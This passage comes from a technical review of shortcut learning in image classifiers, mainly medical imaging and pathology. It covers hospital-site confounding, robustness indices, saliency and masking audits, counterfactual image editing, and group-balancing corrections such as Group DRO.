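They then used cross-validation to test how much the site matters for other predictions. They divided the slides into three parts, trained on two, tested on the third and rotated. In the standard version, slides from one site can appear in both training and test data. In the other version, all slides from a site stay in the same part, and an optimisation program grouped the sites so that each part had nearly the same mix of outcomes.

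Across 58 features, keeping the sites apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict with standard cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer detectable. Some of the changes were:

| Predicted from the slide | AUC, sites shared | AUC, sites kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Three-year progression-free survival, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
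| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Predictions of tumour subtype and grade, which pathologists can see in the tissue, mostly held up, as did predictions of several mutations. Some of the other genetic changes are rare, and an AUC of 0.404, worse than guessing, suggests those estimates are noisy.

Some of the drop could also come from unfamiliar stains that make the real evidence harder to detect. Howard and colleagues therefore looked at slides from the University of Chicago, the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on other slides from this site wrongly assigned African ancestry to patches from patients of European ancestry more often than networks trained without them. This is the error we would expect if the networks used the site to predict ancestry, but the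 test included only three patients of European ancestry.

### Which patches an encoder treats as similar

Foundation models have replaced the networks of 2021 in most of this work. To test whether they still record the hospital, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed the Robustness Index. For every patch i, they find the k patches with the most similar features and count how many share its biological class y and how many share its hospital c:

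R_k = Σ_i Σ_j 1(y_j = y_i) / Σ_i Σ_j 1(c_j = c_i)

Here j runs over the k neighbours, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a breast cancer patch from hospital A has five neighbours: a breast patch from A, a breast patch from B, two colon patches from A and a lung patch from A. Two share its class and four share its hospital, so the index is 2/4 = 0.5. A value above 1 means biology influences similarity more than the hospital does.

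De Jong and colleagues used 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five hospitals, with k set to 50. Of ten foundation models, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h had 0.93 and Phikon-v2 had 0.74. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features identified the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0% accuracy.

They also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier. The breast and colon patches came from all five hospitals, so if the hospital made no difference, the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer should come from the patch's own hospital about a fifth of the time. With Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same hospital in more than 95% of cases. This is good evidence that the hospital caused many of the errors. But a trained classifier can learn to ignore the features that identify the hospital, which a nearest-neighbour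 classifier cannot do because it uses the encoder's similarities as they are.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended the test to 20 models in a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes and 34 hospitals. Its index leaves out neighbours that share both the class and the hospital, since these cannot show which of the two mattered:

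index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours of the same class from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same hospital. The breast patch in the example has an SO of 1 and an OS of 3, so its index is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The index now runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 corresponds to 1 on the older scale for the same neighbours. The journal version, published in 2026, reports robustness deficits in all 20 models.

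Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, tested whether encoders also record which slide a patch came from. They used 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at the same hospital. With seven encoders, a classifier identified the correct slide for 81% to 90% of patches, compared with 11% for guessing. Differences between hospitals cannot explain this, but differences in staining or in the patients' tissue could.

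The researchers then classified the patches by Gleason pattern, the growth pattern that pathologists use to grade prostate cancer. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide and 47% to 60% when they came from different slides. They interpret the gap, 20 to 27 points depending on the encoder, as a measure of how much the classification relies on features specific to the slide.

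Part of the gap arises simply because the slides contain different mixtures of patterns. By the paper's patch counts, always choosing the most common pattern on each slide would be right 55% of the time on average, while always choosing pattern 4, the most common overall, would be right 46% of the time. A classifier using only these frequencies would therefore show a gap of about 9 points. Most encoders also did poorly on new slides, where several barely beat always choosing pattern 4.

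HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue, classified patterns on new slides best and also revealed most clearly which slide a patch came from. An encoder can therefore carry a lot of information about the slide and still do the task at least as well as others. The ranking of the encoders is uncertain, though, because there were only nine slides.

### Planting a link between hospital and diagnosis

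Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether the hospital information in an encoder affects predictions for whole slides. They used four two-class tasks, such as telling benign from malignant skin tumours, each with slides from two hospitals. They kept the number of training slides fixed and strengthened the link between hospital and class in five steps, from a Cramér's V of 0 to 1. If both classes and both hospitals are equally common, a V of 0.5 means that 75% of slides come from the hospital linked to their class, and a V of 1 means that all of them do. In the test slides, hospital and class were unrelated.

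They combined six frozen encoders with two aggregators and repeated each condition with ten random selections of training slides. Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger. Because only the training selection changed, the drop is direct evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The last step is an extreme case because no training slide contradicts the shortcut.

To summarise each combination in one number, Carretero and colleagues plotted balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) against V and took the area under the curve:

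score = Σ ½ · [BACC(V_t) + BACC(V_t−1)] · (V_t − V_t−1)

The score mixes robustness with general ability, so a model that stayed at 67% would score the same as one that fell steadily from 84% to 50%.

Scores varied much more between encoders than between aggregators. ABMIL, an attention-based aggregator, scored 1.2 points higher on average than TransMIL, which lets patches influence one another before it combines them. CONCH and KEEP, encoders that learned from images paired with text, did far better than the other encoders on the two TCGA tasks. On ordinary photographs, by contrast, Ramos and colleagues found that caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive to compression. Text about tumours may make the diagnosis easier to extract from the features, but the experiment did not test this.

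The researchers also tried to remove the hospital's influence with ComBat, a method that other scientists developed for gene-expression data. Roughly, it estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches every feature and then reverses the change:

corrected feature = (feature − hospital's shift) / hospital's scale

The score fell in 34 of the 48 combinations of encoder, aggregator and dataset and rose in 14. These are the scores with ABMIL on two of the datasets, before and after ComBat:

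| Encoder | Lymph nodes (CAMELYON16) | Breast cancer type (TCGA) |
|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 79.1 → 81.1 | 88.8 → 84.8 |
| KEEP | 54.8 → 59.8 | 85.7 → 77.2 |
| Virchow2 | 65.5 → 63.4 | 66.6 → 65.2 |
| UNI2 | 63.6 → 63.4 | 67.2 → 65.9 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 56.2 → 56.0 | 65.2 → 63.2 |
| KAIKO | 61.6 → 62.5 | 61.7 → 61.0 |

Subtracting each hospital's average from its slides can remove the tumour's effect along with the stain's. Suppose a tumour raises a feature by 1 and hospital A's stain raises it by 2. If all tumour slides come from A and all healthy ones from B, the hospital averages are 3 and 0, and subtracting them leaves 0 for every slide. If each hospital instead has equal numbers of tumour and healthy slides, the averages are 2.5 and 0.5, and subtracting them leaves +0.5 for tumours and −0.5 for healthy tissue.

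ComBat is meant to preserve biological differences, but when hospital and diagnosis coincide completely, no method can determine from the features alone which of the two caused a difference. This may explain some of the losses, but not why ComBat usually helped on the lymph-node slides and almost always hurt on the breast cancer slides.

### Retraining the encoder

Another approach is to change the encoder itself. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models and raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. On the Camelyon patches, Phikon-v2's original index was 0.019, meaning that for each neighbour that matched a patch in class but not hospital, about 52 matched in hospital but not class. Fine-tuning raised the index to 0.70, although the training data included none of the five Camelyon hospitals.

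Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Waiv, do not describe their training recipe. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes one called SPECTRA, which uses a public dataset of adjacent slices of the same tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. The images are aligned, so each location appears under 91 combinations of stain and scanner.

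At each step, SPECTRA picks two combinations and 900 locations. For every patch from one combination, the encoder has to find the patch from the same location among the 900 from the other. Leaving out some weighting terms, the loss for location i is

loss = −log( e^(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij / τ) )

where s_ij is the similarity between location i under the first combination and location j under the second, and τ = 0.07 controls how strongly the loss penalises near misses. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so these cannot help the encoder choose. Only the tissue can. Training changes small added components that amount to less than 5% of the encoder's parameters.

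The two recipes led to similar PathoROB scores:

| Encoder | Original | After Waiv's recipe | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's PathoROB scores are somewhat inflated because its developers used that benchmark to decide when to stop training. They did not use the other benchmarks for this, and the average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks still rose for all seven encoders they tried. On the PathoROB patches, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy hardly changed even where the index rose sharply, so a better index does not guarantee a more accurate diagnosis.

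Filiot and colleagues also found that performance on other benchmarks usually improved, and they suggest that hospital traces act as noise for later classifiers. They acknowledge that the index does not measure how well a model performs a particular prediction task at a new hospital. Researchers could repeat the experiment by Carretero and colleagues with the retrained encoders to see whether a slide-level network still learns a planted link.

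Their analysis of H-Optimus-0 may help explain why simple corrections fall short. In a two-dimensional plot, changing the scanner seemed mainly to shift all the features by a similar amount, which a method like ComBat could reverse. But when the researchers tested how well each layer matched patches across scanners, they found that fine-tuning had improved matching well before the output layer. The fine-tuned model reached a given matching quality about eight layers earlier than the original model. They conclude that correcting the final features can remove only part of the difference between scanners.

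### A shortcut created by cutting

Patching can also create a spurious correlation. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) studied images from a microscope that records three kinds of optical signal. The images were several thousand pixels wide, much smaller than whole slides. Experts had outlined the tumours. The researchers cut the images into patches and labelled a patch positive if it contained at least one tumour pixel.

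A patch without tissue cannot contain a tumour, so nearly empty patches are almost always negative. The tumours in these images were also large and had little healthy tissue around them. The amount of tissue in a patch therefore predicted its label:

tissue ratio = (tumour pixels + healthy tissue pixels) / all pixels in the patch

A ResNet-50 with standard training did worse on patches with little tumour and on healthy patches with a lot of tissue. The first result is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a few tumour pixels are hard to recognise anyway. The errors on healthy patches are better evidence, though a patch with more tissue also has more places where a false alarm could occur.

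To correct the model, Asaad and colleagues divided the patches into those with little and those with much tissue, which gave four groups when combined with the labels. They used GERNE, a method that compares two batches of training images at each step. One batch has the usual correlation and the other is closer to balanced. If g_b and g_lb are the changes to the weights that the two batches call for, GERNE uses

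g = g_lb + β · (g_lb − g_b)

Suppose the usual batch pushes the network to rely on tissue amount with strength 1, and the more balanced batch does so with strength 0.4. With β = 0.5, the combined push is 0.4 + 0.5 · (0.4 − 1) = 0.1. The method extrapolates from the two batches to approximate the effect of a batch more balanced than either.

The researchers tried two boundaries between "little" and "much" tissue, 10% and 3% of the patch. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

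| Training, and how they chose the final model | Worst group, 10% | Class average, 10% | Worst group, 3% | Class average, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, by class average | 63.8 | 93.5 | 48.9 | 93.5 |
| Standard, by worst group | 73.5 | 92.3 | 69.5 | 92.9 |
| GERNE, by worst group | 80.9 | 90.9 | 76.4 | 88.6 |

GERNE raised worst-group accuracy by about 7 points in both cases. Selecting the standard model by its worst-group accuracy instead of its class average had already raised it by 10 and 21 points. GERNE also lowered the class average, by 1.4 points with the first boundary and 4.3 with the second. A surgeon might accept that loss, because the patches with little tissue include the edges of tumours, where deciding how much to cut away matters most.

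Developers usually discard empty background from whole slides before training, as Carretero and colleagues did. This removes the patches that contribute most to the correlation between tissue amount and the label, but partly filled patches remain at the edge of the tissue. Asaad and colleagues plan to study how patch size changes this correlation.

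## How can a shortcut be found, and why is a large image harder to search?

An internal test contains the same correlation as the training data, so it cannot reveal a shortcut, and the network that relies on the shortcut most may even score highest. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and varied the share of positive training images that showed a pacemaker. When every positive image showed one, the network's AUC was 0.98 on a test set with the same correlation and 0.58 on a balanced one. A network trained on balanced data scored 0.72 and 0.73 respectively, so a developer using internal tests alone would have chosen the first network.

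A balanced test exposes the problem only if someone has recorded which patients have a pacemaker. Weng and colleagues also point out that if pacemakers usually appear with text markers, the AUCs cannot show which of the two the network used. Researchers have therefore tried to look inside the network, or to change the image and see whether its prediction changes.

### Grad-CAM and its grid

Saliency maps require no record of the attribute, so they are an obvious place to start. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of a network, which produces a stack of feature maps. Each is a small grid of numbers, and each cell describes one part of the image. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), n the number of cells and z the network's score for the class of interest. Then

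w_k = (1 / n) · Σ ∂z / ∂A_k(i, j), summed over all cells

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ w_k · A_k(i, j)), summed over all feature maps

The weight w_k is how much a small increase in feature map k changes the score on average. Suppose there are two feature maps with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and their values in one cell are 4 and 5. The cell gets 0.5 · 4 − 0.2 · 5 = 1. Software then stretches the grid of results over the image and colours it, which makes the resulting map look more detailed than it is.

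In a ResNet-50, this grid is 32 times narrower than the input image. For an X-ray 3,000 pixels wide that developers have shrunk to 224,

cells across the map: 224 / 32 = 7

original pixels per cell: 3,000 / 7 ≈ 430

The map therefore has only 49 values. A metal token 60 pixels wide in the original would fill about 2% of one cell, so the map could not distinguish it from the shoulder next to it. The precision is even lower in practice, because each cell also depends on pixels outside its own square. The same coarseness made it hard to interpret the heat maps in Wollek and colleagues' study of X-ray resolution.

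If the network took the full image of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels as input, each cell would cover only 32 by 32 pixels, but the map would have about 94 by 94 cells, or 8,800. A cue that affects the whole image, such as brightness, is a problem at any size because it raises every cell by a similar amount. A program that stretches the colours of each map to the full range will then emphasise the small differences that remain.

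### Do the maps show what the network learned?

Adebayo and colleagues examined whether such maps help people find shortcuts they do not already suspect (*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, 2022). In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues describe the results of this study and an earlier one by Adebayo's group as mixed. Weng and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that the maps are of limited use for finding unsuspected shortcuts.

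A more recent experiment suggests one reason. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from as many of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal, and in a third it did not appear at all. The AUCs confirm that only the first version taught the networks a shortcut:

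| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Clark and colleagues then applied five saliency methods, not including Grad-CAM, to the networks. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. The maps highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those that had never seen one in training. If the maps had reflected what the networks had learned, this ratio should have been much higher for the networks that used the watermark. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while the link between watermark and class in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection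 filter, which uses no trained network.

The maps may be less wrong than this implies. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when the test images had them, so the watermark affected their answers. A map that highlights the watermark could be accurate about what disturbs the network, but it cannot show whether training linked the watermark to a class, which is what makes it a shortcut. For one method, layer-wise relevance propagation, the researchers used the same settings that had highlighted the photographer's watermark on the horse pictures. That watermark appeared unevenly across the classes, so a shortcut is still plausible, but the heat map is weaker evidence for it than it seemed.

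Even when the right evidence is known, a saliency map often misses it. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested maps from three types of network on 1,345 mammograms in which radiologists had outlined a cancer. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours because it looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do. A map counted as a hit if its highest point lay within 5 mm of the cancer. Grad-CAM, whose cells were about 6 mm wide, hit 58% of the cancers in non-dense breasts and 44% of those in dense breasts.

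Much of that gap came from differences in the type of cancer. The maps did worse on calcifications, which are clusters of tiny specks and made up 59% of the cancers in dense breasts but 32% of those in non-dense breasts. Adjusting for this and other differences between the cases reduced the gap in hits from 14 points to about 8, and the remaining gap was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

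Jaheen also filled in each cancer with the surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the network's score with the fall after filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere. The networks relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, so some of the maps that peaked elsewhere may have been accurate. The audit did not look for shortcuts, but it suggests that heat maps would be an uncertain way to find them. In non-dense breasts, 42% of the maps peaked away from the cancer, which could be because the map was poor, the network relied on something else, or both.

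### Covering the evidence

The filling-in test is an example of masking, which changes the image and measures the effect on the network. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used masking on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, at 512 by 512 pixels. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on whole X-rays, on X-rays with the lungs covered, and on X-rays with only the lungs visible. A cover that follows the outline of the lungs still shows their shape, so they repeated the experiment with a rectangular cover.

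With the entire rectangle covered, the networks still detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with an AUC of at least 0.85 and pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so these details do not fully account for the result. A radiology resident who looked at a sample of the X-rays with the lungs covered found only 2 of the 35 conditions present.

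A network trained on X-rays without the lungs shows that the rest of the image contains useful information, but not that a network trained on whole X-rays uses it. Networks trained on whole X-rays did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible, for all five conditions, which is strong evidence that they used the surroundings. Not all of that information was spurious, because an effusion collects in the space around the lungs and an enlarged heart lies between them. The networks may also have done worse with only the lungs visible partly because they had seen nothing like two lungs on a black background in training.

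The same researchers tested networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and specifically from the size of the pale cup at its centre relative to the disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. The AUCs showed nothing suspicious:

| Training and test images | AUC |
|---|---|
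| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle containing the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc covered along its outline | 0.58 |
| Rectangle containing the disc covered | 0.44 |

The networks did best with the disc and little better than chance without it, as they should. Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the cut-out area in images of only one class. The smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the networks trained only on discs from 0.78 to 1.0. These networks had evidently learned to judge by the size of the visible area. SHAP, the saliency method the researchers used, highlighted the disc, so a heat map would have looked reassuring.

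This test changed the size of the cut-out, not the disc itself, so it does not prove that a network trained on whole photographs uses disc size. It does show that masking a region reveals whether a network needs that region, but not which property of it the network uses. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relied on it could do worse for patients poorly represented in the training data.

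Masking is also harder when a cue appears in many places. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, most regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital system, so covering any one of them would change very little. Researchers would have to cover several at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly with image size. There are 1,176 possible pairs of 49 regions, but about 39 million pairs of the 8,800 cells in a 3,000-pixel image.

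### Testing a suspected attribute

If researchers already suspect an attribute, such as the patient's sex, they can test whether the network depends on it without searching the image. A linear probe can show whether the network encodes the attribute, but not whether its predictions depend on it. Brown and colleagues proposed a method for testing this dependence in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). As Weng and colleagues describe it, the method retrains the network several times with a second output that predicts the attribute, to vary how strongly the network encodes it. If the performance gaps between patient groups grow as the encoding gets stronger, the attribute is probably acting as a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Brown and colleagues' medical networks often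 encoded age or sex, but that this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

Achara and colleagues found something similar with chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 images, all but 50 of which followed a link between effusion and sex. A probe predicted sex from the network's features with an AUC of 0.924. The AUC was nearly the same, 0.909, for a network trained on balanced data, although that network's worst-group accuracy was much higher. With InceptionV3, another type of network, balanced data lowered the probe's AUC more, from 0.877 to 0.758, but the network still encoded sex.

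Their own method, OSCAR, compares three networks. One is the network under suspicion, the second predicts the same target but learned from balanced data, and the third predicts the attribute. The comparison has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map of every test image with each network.
2. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their average saliency.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.
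4. Calculate how closely the suspected network's ranking follows the attribute network's, after allowing for the similarity of both to the balanced network's.

The last step uses a partial correlation. If r_TA, r_TB and r_AB are the correlations between the rankings of the suspected network T, the attribute network A and the balanced network B, then

partial correlation = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

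Suppose the balanced network has a correlation of 0.6 with the suspected network (r_TB) and 0.5 with the attribute network (r_AB). If the correlation between the suspected and attribute networks (r_TA) were 0.3, the partial correlation would be 0, because their shared similarity to the balanced network would fully account for it. If r_TA were 0.6, the partial correlation would be about 0.43.

For the X-ray networks trained with only 50 exceptions, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and the choice of regions. It fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues added more exceptions to the training data. For networks that recognised blond hair in celebrity photographs, it fell below zero. The researchers suggest that signs of a person's sex appear in particular parts of a face but more widely across a chest X-ray, partly because of the shadow of breast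 tissue.

OSCAR avoids one weakness of reading single heat maps because it compares the suspected network with another on the same images. Prominent edges should affect all three networks' maps, so the partial correlation would discount much of their influence. But the method requires labels for the attribute, enough images to train a balanced network, and images aligned closely enough for a region to mean the same thing in each.

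The method is also limited by Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Achara and colleagues used photographs and X-rays at 224 by 224 pixels, for which a ResNet-50 gives a Grad-CAM map of only 49 values. One of their partitions has 256 regions, so neighbouring regions often share the same information. Their significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

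### Editing the image

Counterfactual images test dependence more directly, but they are hard to make. Weng and colleagues' method, FastDiME, can remove an object such as a pacemaker from an X-ray, or add one. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The method adds noise to the X-ray and then removes the noise in steps. When the goal is to remove a pacemaker, a separate classifier steers the image towards "no pacemaker" at each step, while penalties keep it close to the original.

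The classifier needs a clean image to judge, but halfway through the process the image is still noisy. An earlier method, DiME, solved this by running the whole denoising process again at every step, so T steps took work proportional to T². FastDiME estimates the clean image in one calculation:

clean estimate = (noisy image − √(1 − ᾱ) · estimated noise) / √ᾱ

Here ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The estimate is blurry at first but good enough to guide the edit. The total computation is proportional to T. Editing 1,000 photographs of 128 by 128 pixels took 46 minutes instead of more than 12 hours. In the second half of the process, the method also restores the original pixels wherever the estimate differs little from them, which confines the edit to a small area.

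To check that the edits measure reliance, Weng and colleagues applied them to networks trained with different degrees of correlation, using medical images of 224 by 224 pixels. They recorded the average absolute change in the predicted probability of disease after an edit:

| Edited object and diagnosis | In all positive training images | In 75% | In 50% (balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
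| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The changes were larger for the networks with stronger shortcuts, as intended. But editing the pacemaker changed the prediction by 0.12 even for the network trained on balanced data. Those changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the edits had probably altered other details as well. A single figure from such an audit is therefore hard to interpret without a balanced network for comparison.

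An editor can also learn the correlation it is supposed to test. If most X-rays with pacemakers in its training data show large hearts, the editor may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. The diagnosis would then change for a valid reason, the smaller heart, but the audit would wrongly report a shortcut. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the steering classifier only on patients with the disease, but they say the risk remains a limitation.

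RoentMod, the tool Cooke and colleagues used to add diseases to chest X-rays, edits images according to text instructions. It combines a published generator of chest X-rays with image-editing software, without further training. An edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card. When the researchers mixed edited X-rays with real ones, radiologists judged about 97% of the edited ones realistic. It is less certain whether the edits left the patient's other features unchanged. By one automatic measure of similarity, an edited X-ray was closer to the original than a real later X-ray of the same patient, but by another measure it was further away.

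Cooke and colleagues also added edited X-rays to the training data of a new network. On NIH images, its AUC for pneumonia was 0.746, compared with 0.678 for an existing network trained only on real NIH images. On PadChest, the new network did better for five of six diseases. Most of the unwanted changes in its predictions disappeared, but it tended to miss a disease when another was present, because each edited training image had been given only one. The researchers had replaced one shortcut with a weaker one in the opposite direction. They found the new shortcut by testing the network on more edited images, but that test would not have revealed an error common to all the editor's images.

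An editor's working resolution limits which cues it can test. If it reduces a 3,000-pixel X-ray to 224 pixels, a wire 10 pixels wide becomes thinner than one pixel, too thin for the editor to represent or remove. Cooke and colleagues describe 512 by 512 pixels, the output size of another X-ray editor, as relatively high resolution.

An edited X-ray enlarged to test a high-resolution network would lack the original's fine texture and carry traces of resizing, and the network might respond to either. Editors built on Stable Diffusion, such as RoentMod, change fine texture even without resizing, because their image encoder reduces each 8-by-8-pixel block to four numbers. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may include changes too subtle for a reader to see. One safeguard would be to pass each X-ray through the editor twice, once with the edit and once without, and compare the network's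 outputs for the two copies.

### Searching without a suspect

FastDiME, RoentMod and OSCAR all start from a list of things to test. Neuhaus and colleagues tried to find spurious cues across all 1,000 classes of ImageNet without such a list. A network's score for a class is a weighted sum of its internal features. The researchers applied principal component analysis to these weighted features, separately for the training images of each class, to find the main ways in which the images differ. The score for class k then becomes

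score_k(x) = Σ α_l(x) + constant, summed over all components l

where α_l(x) is the amount that component l adds to the score of image x. About 15% of the hummingbird pictures show a bird feeder, for example, and one component turned out to measure how much of a feeder an image contains.

For each of the 128 components with the most variation, a program started from a plain grey image and changed it to make α_l as large as possible. If the resulting image showed a feeder without a bird and the network still confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone was enough to produce that classification. With an ordinary network, this process would produce meaningless noise, so the researchers used one trained to resist adversarial examples.

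The program kept the ten components per class whose generated images gave the most confident answers. A person then looked at each generated image and at the five training images with the highest values of α_l, along with their heat maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 230 classes.

The researchers confirmed many of these shortcuts with real photographs. Four networks classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. ImageNet's test set does not reveal such errors, because it has few photographs of a feeder alone and no label for feeders.

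Neuhaus and colleagues then collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features and measured how well networks separate them from pictures that actually show the class. They scored this by AUC, where 1 would mean that the cue never misled the network. A ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet averaged 0.803, and one first trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes averaged 0.910. The higher score may be partly because some of the cues, including bird feeders, have their own classes in the larger version. The researchers had selected photographs that fooled at least two of four networks, so the scores are better for comparing networks than for estimating how often such errors occur in practice.

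The search depends on a person recognising the cue. That person would not recognise an unusual pattern of noise as a cue, even if it appeared in the generated image. It might not appear at all, because a network trained to ignore small changes in pixel values would probably also ignore faint traces of compression or scanning. The method would therefore be poorly suited to the cues that Stojnić and colleagues found in image encoders.

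### Which difficulties come from image size?

The search for a shortcut depends first on the size of the image that reaches the network. If developers shrink every X-ray to 224 pixels, the network cannot use any mark that disappears in the process, so an auditor need not look for it. The original can still show what a highlighted area contains. For example, a few grey pixels may turn out to be a hospital's token.

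Searching for a shortcut takes more work when the network receives a large image. The gigapixel slide described earlier yields almost 96,000 patches, and a person who spent one second on each would need about 27 hours. Automatic tests are faster, but they produce more false alarms as the number of regions grows. If researchers test each of 49 regions at the usual 5% level, they can expect two or three to look important by chance. With 8,800 regions, they can expect 440. A stricter threshold would remove most of these, but it would also hide weak cues unless the test set were larger.

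These difficulties come from searching the pixels, which is unnecessary when an attribute such as the hospital is already recorded. Carretero and colleagues created a link between hospital and diagnosis without needing to know where on the slide the hospital's traces were, and their test would have been no harder with ten times as many pixels. The same is true of comparing accuracy between patients with and without a chest drain.

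Not knowing which attribute to test is a problem at any resolution. The glaucoma networks used small photographs and a single known region, yet masking still did not reveal their reliance on size until somebody thought to test for it, and a sharper photograph would not have suggested that test. High resolution makes this problem worse mainly when the cue is unrecorded and fine enough to need the extra pixels. Heat maps are then too coarse to isolate the cue, and editors may be unable to reproduce it. How much worse is unknown, because none of these studies repeated its search on the same images at several resolutions.

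## What works when the shortcut is known and labelled?

Developers can correct a network without finding the shortcut in the pixels if they have labels for it, such as whether a patient has a chest drain or what background is behind a bird. Some methods need these labels for every training image, while others need them only for a small additional set.

### Balancing the groups

The simplest correction gives every group the same total weight in training. If n is the number of training images and n_g the number in group g, each image in one of four groups gets the weight

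w_g = n / (4 · n_g)

For Waterbirds, n / 4 is about 1,199, and the weights are:

| Group | Images | Weight per image |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.51 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.41 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 |

After weighting, a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Waterbirds then make up half the weighted data on each background, so a rule that used only the background would be right 50% of the time instead of 95%.

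Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by drawing images from each with equal probability, and worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0%. This kept all 4,795 images available, whereas cutting each group to 56 would have left only 224. For every 4,795 images it processed, the network processed each image of a waterbird on land about 21 times.

The weights stop mattering once a network classifies every training image correctly, as the experiments on network size showed. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tuned the weight decay and the stopping point, choosing the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. About 600 of that set's roughly 1,200 images show a bird on a misleading background, compared with 240 images in the training set. The researchers point out that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation images were as skewed as the training images,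 as they usually are outside a benchmark.

### Group DRO

Equal weights take no account of how hard each group is. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average loss in group g. Sagawa and colleagues solve this with a second set of weights q_g, one for each group, which add up to 1. Each training step does the following:

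1. Draw images from one group g and compute their loss.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the q's so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the network to reduce this loss, with a step proportional to q_g.

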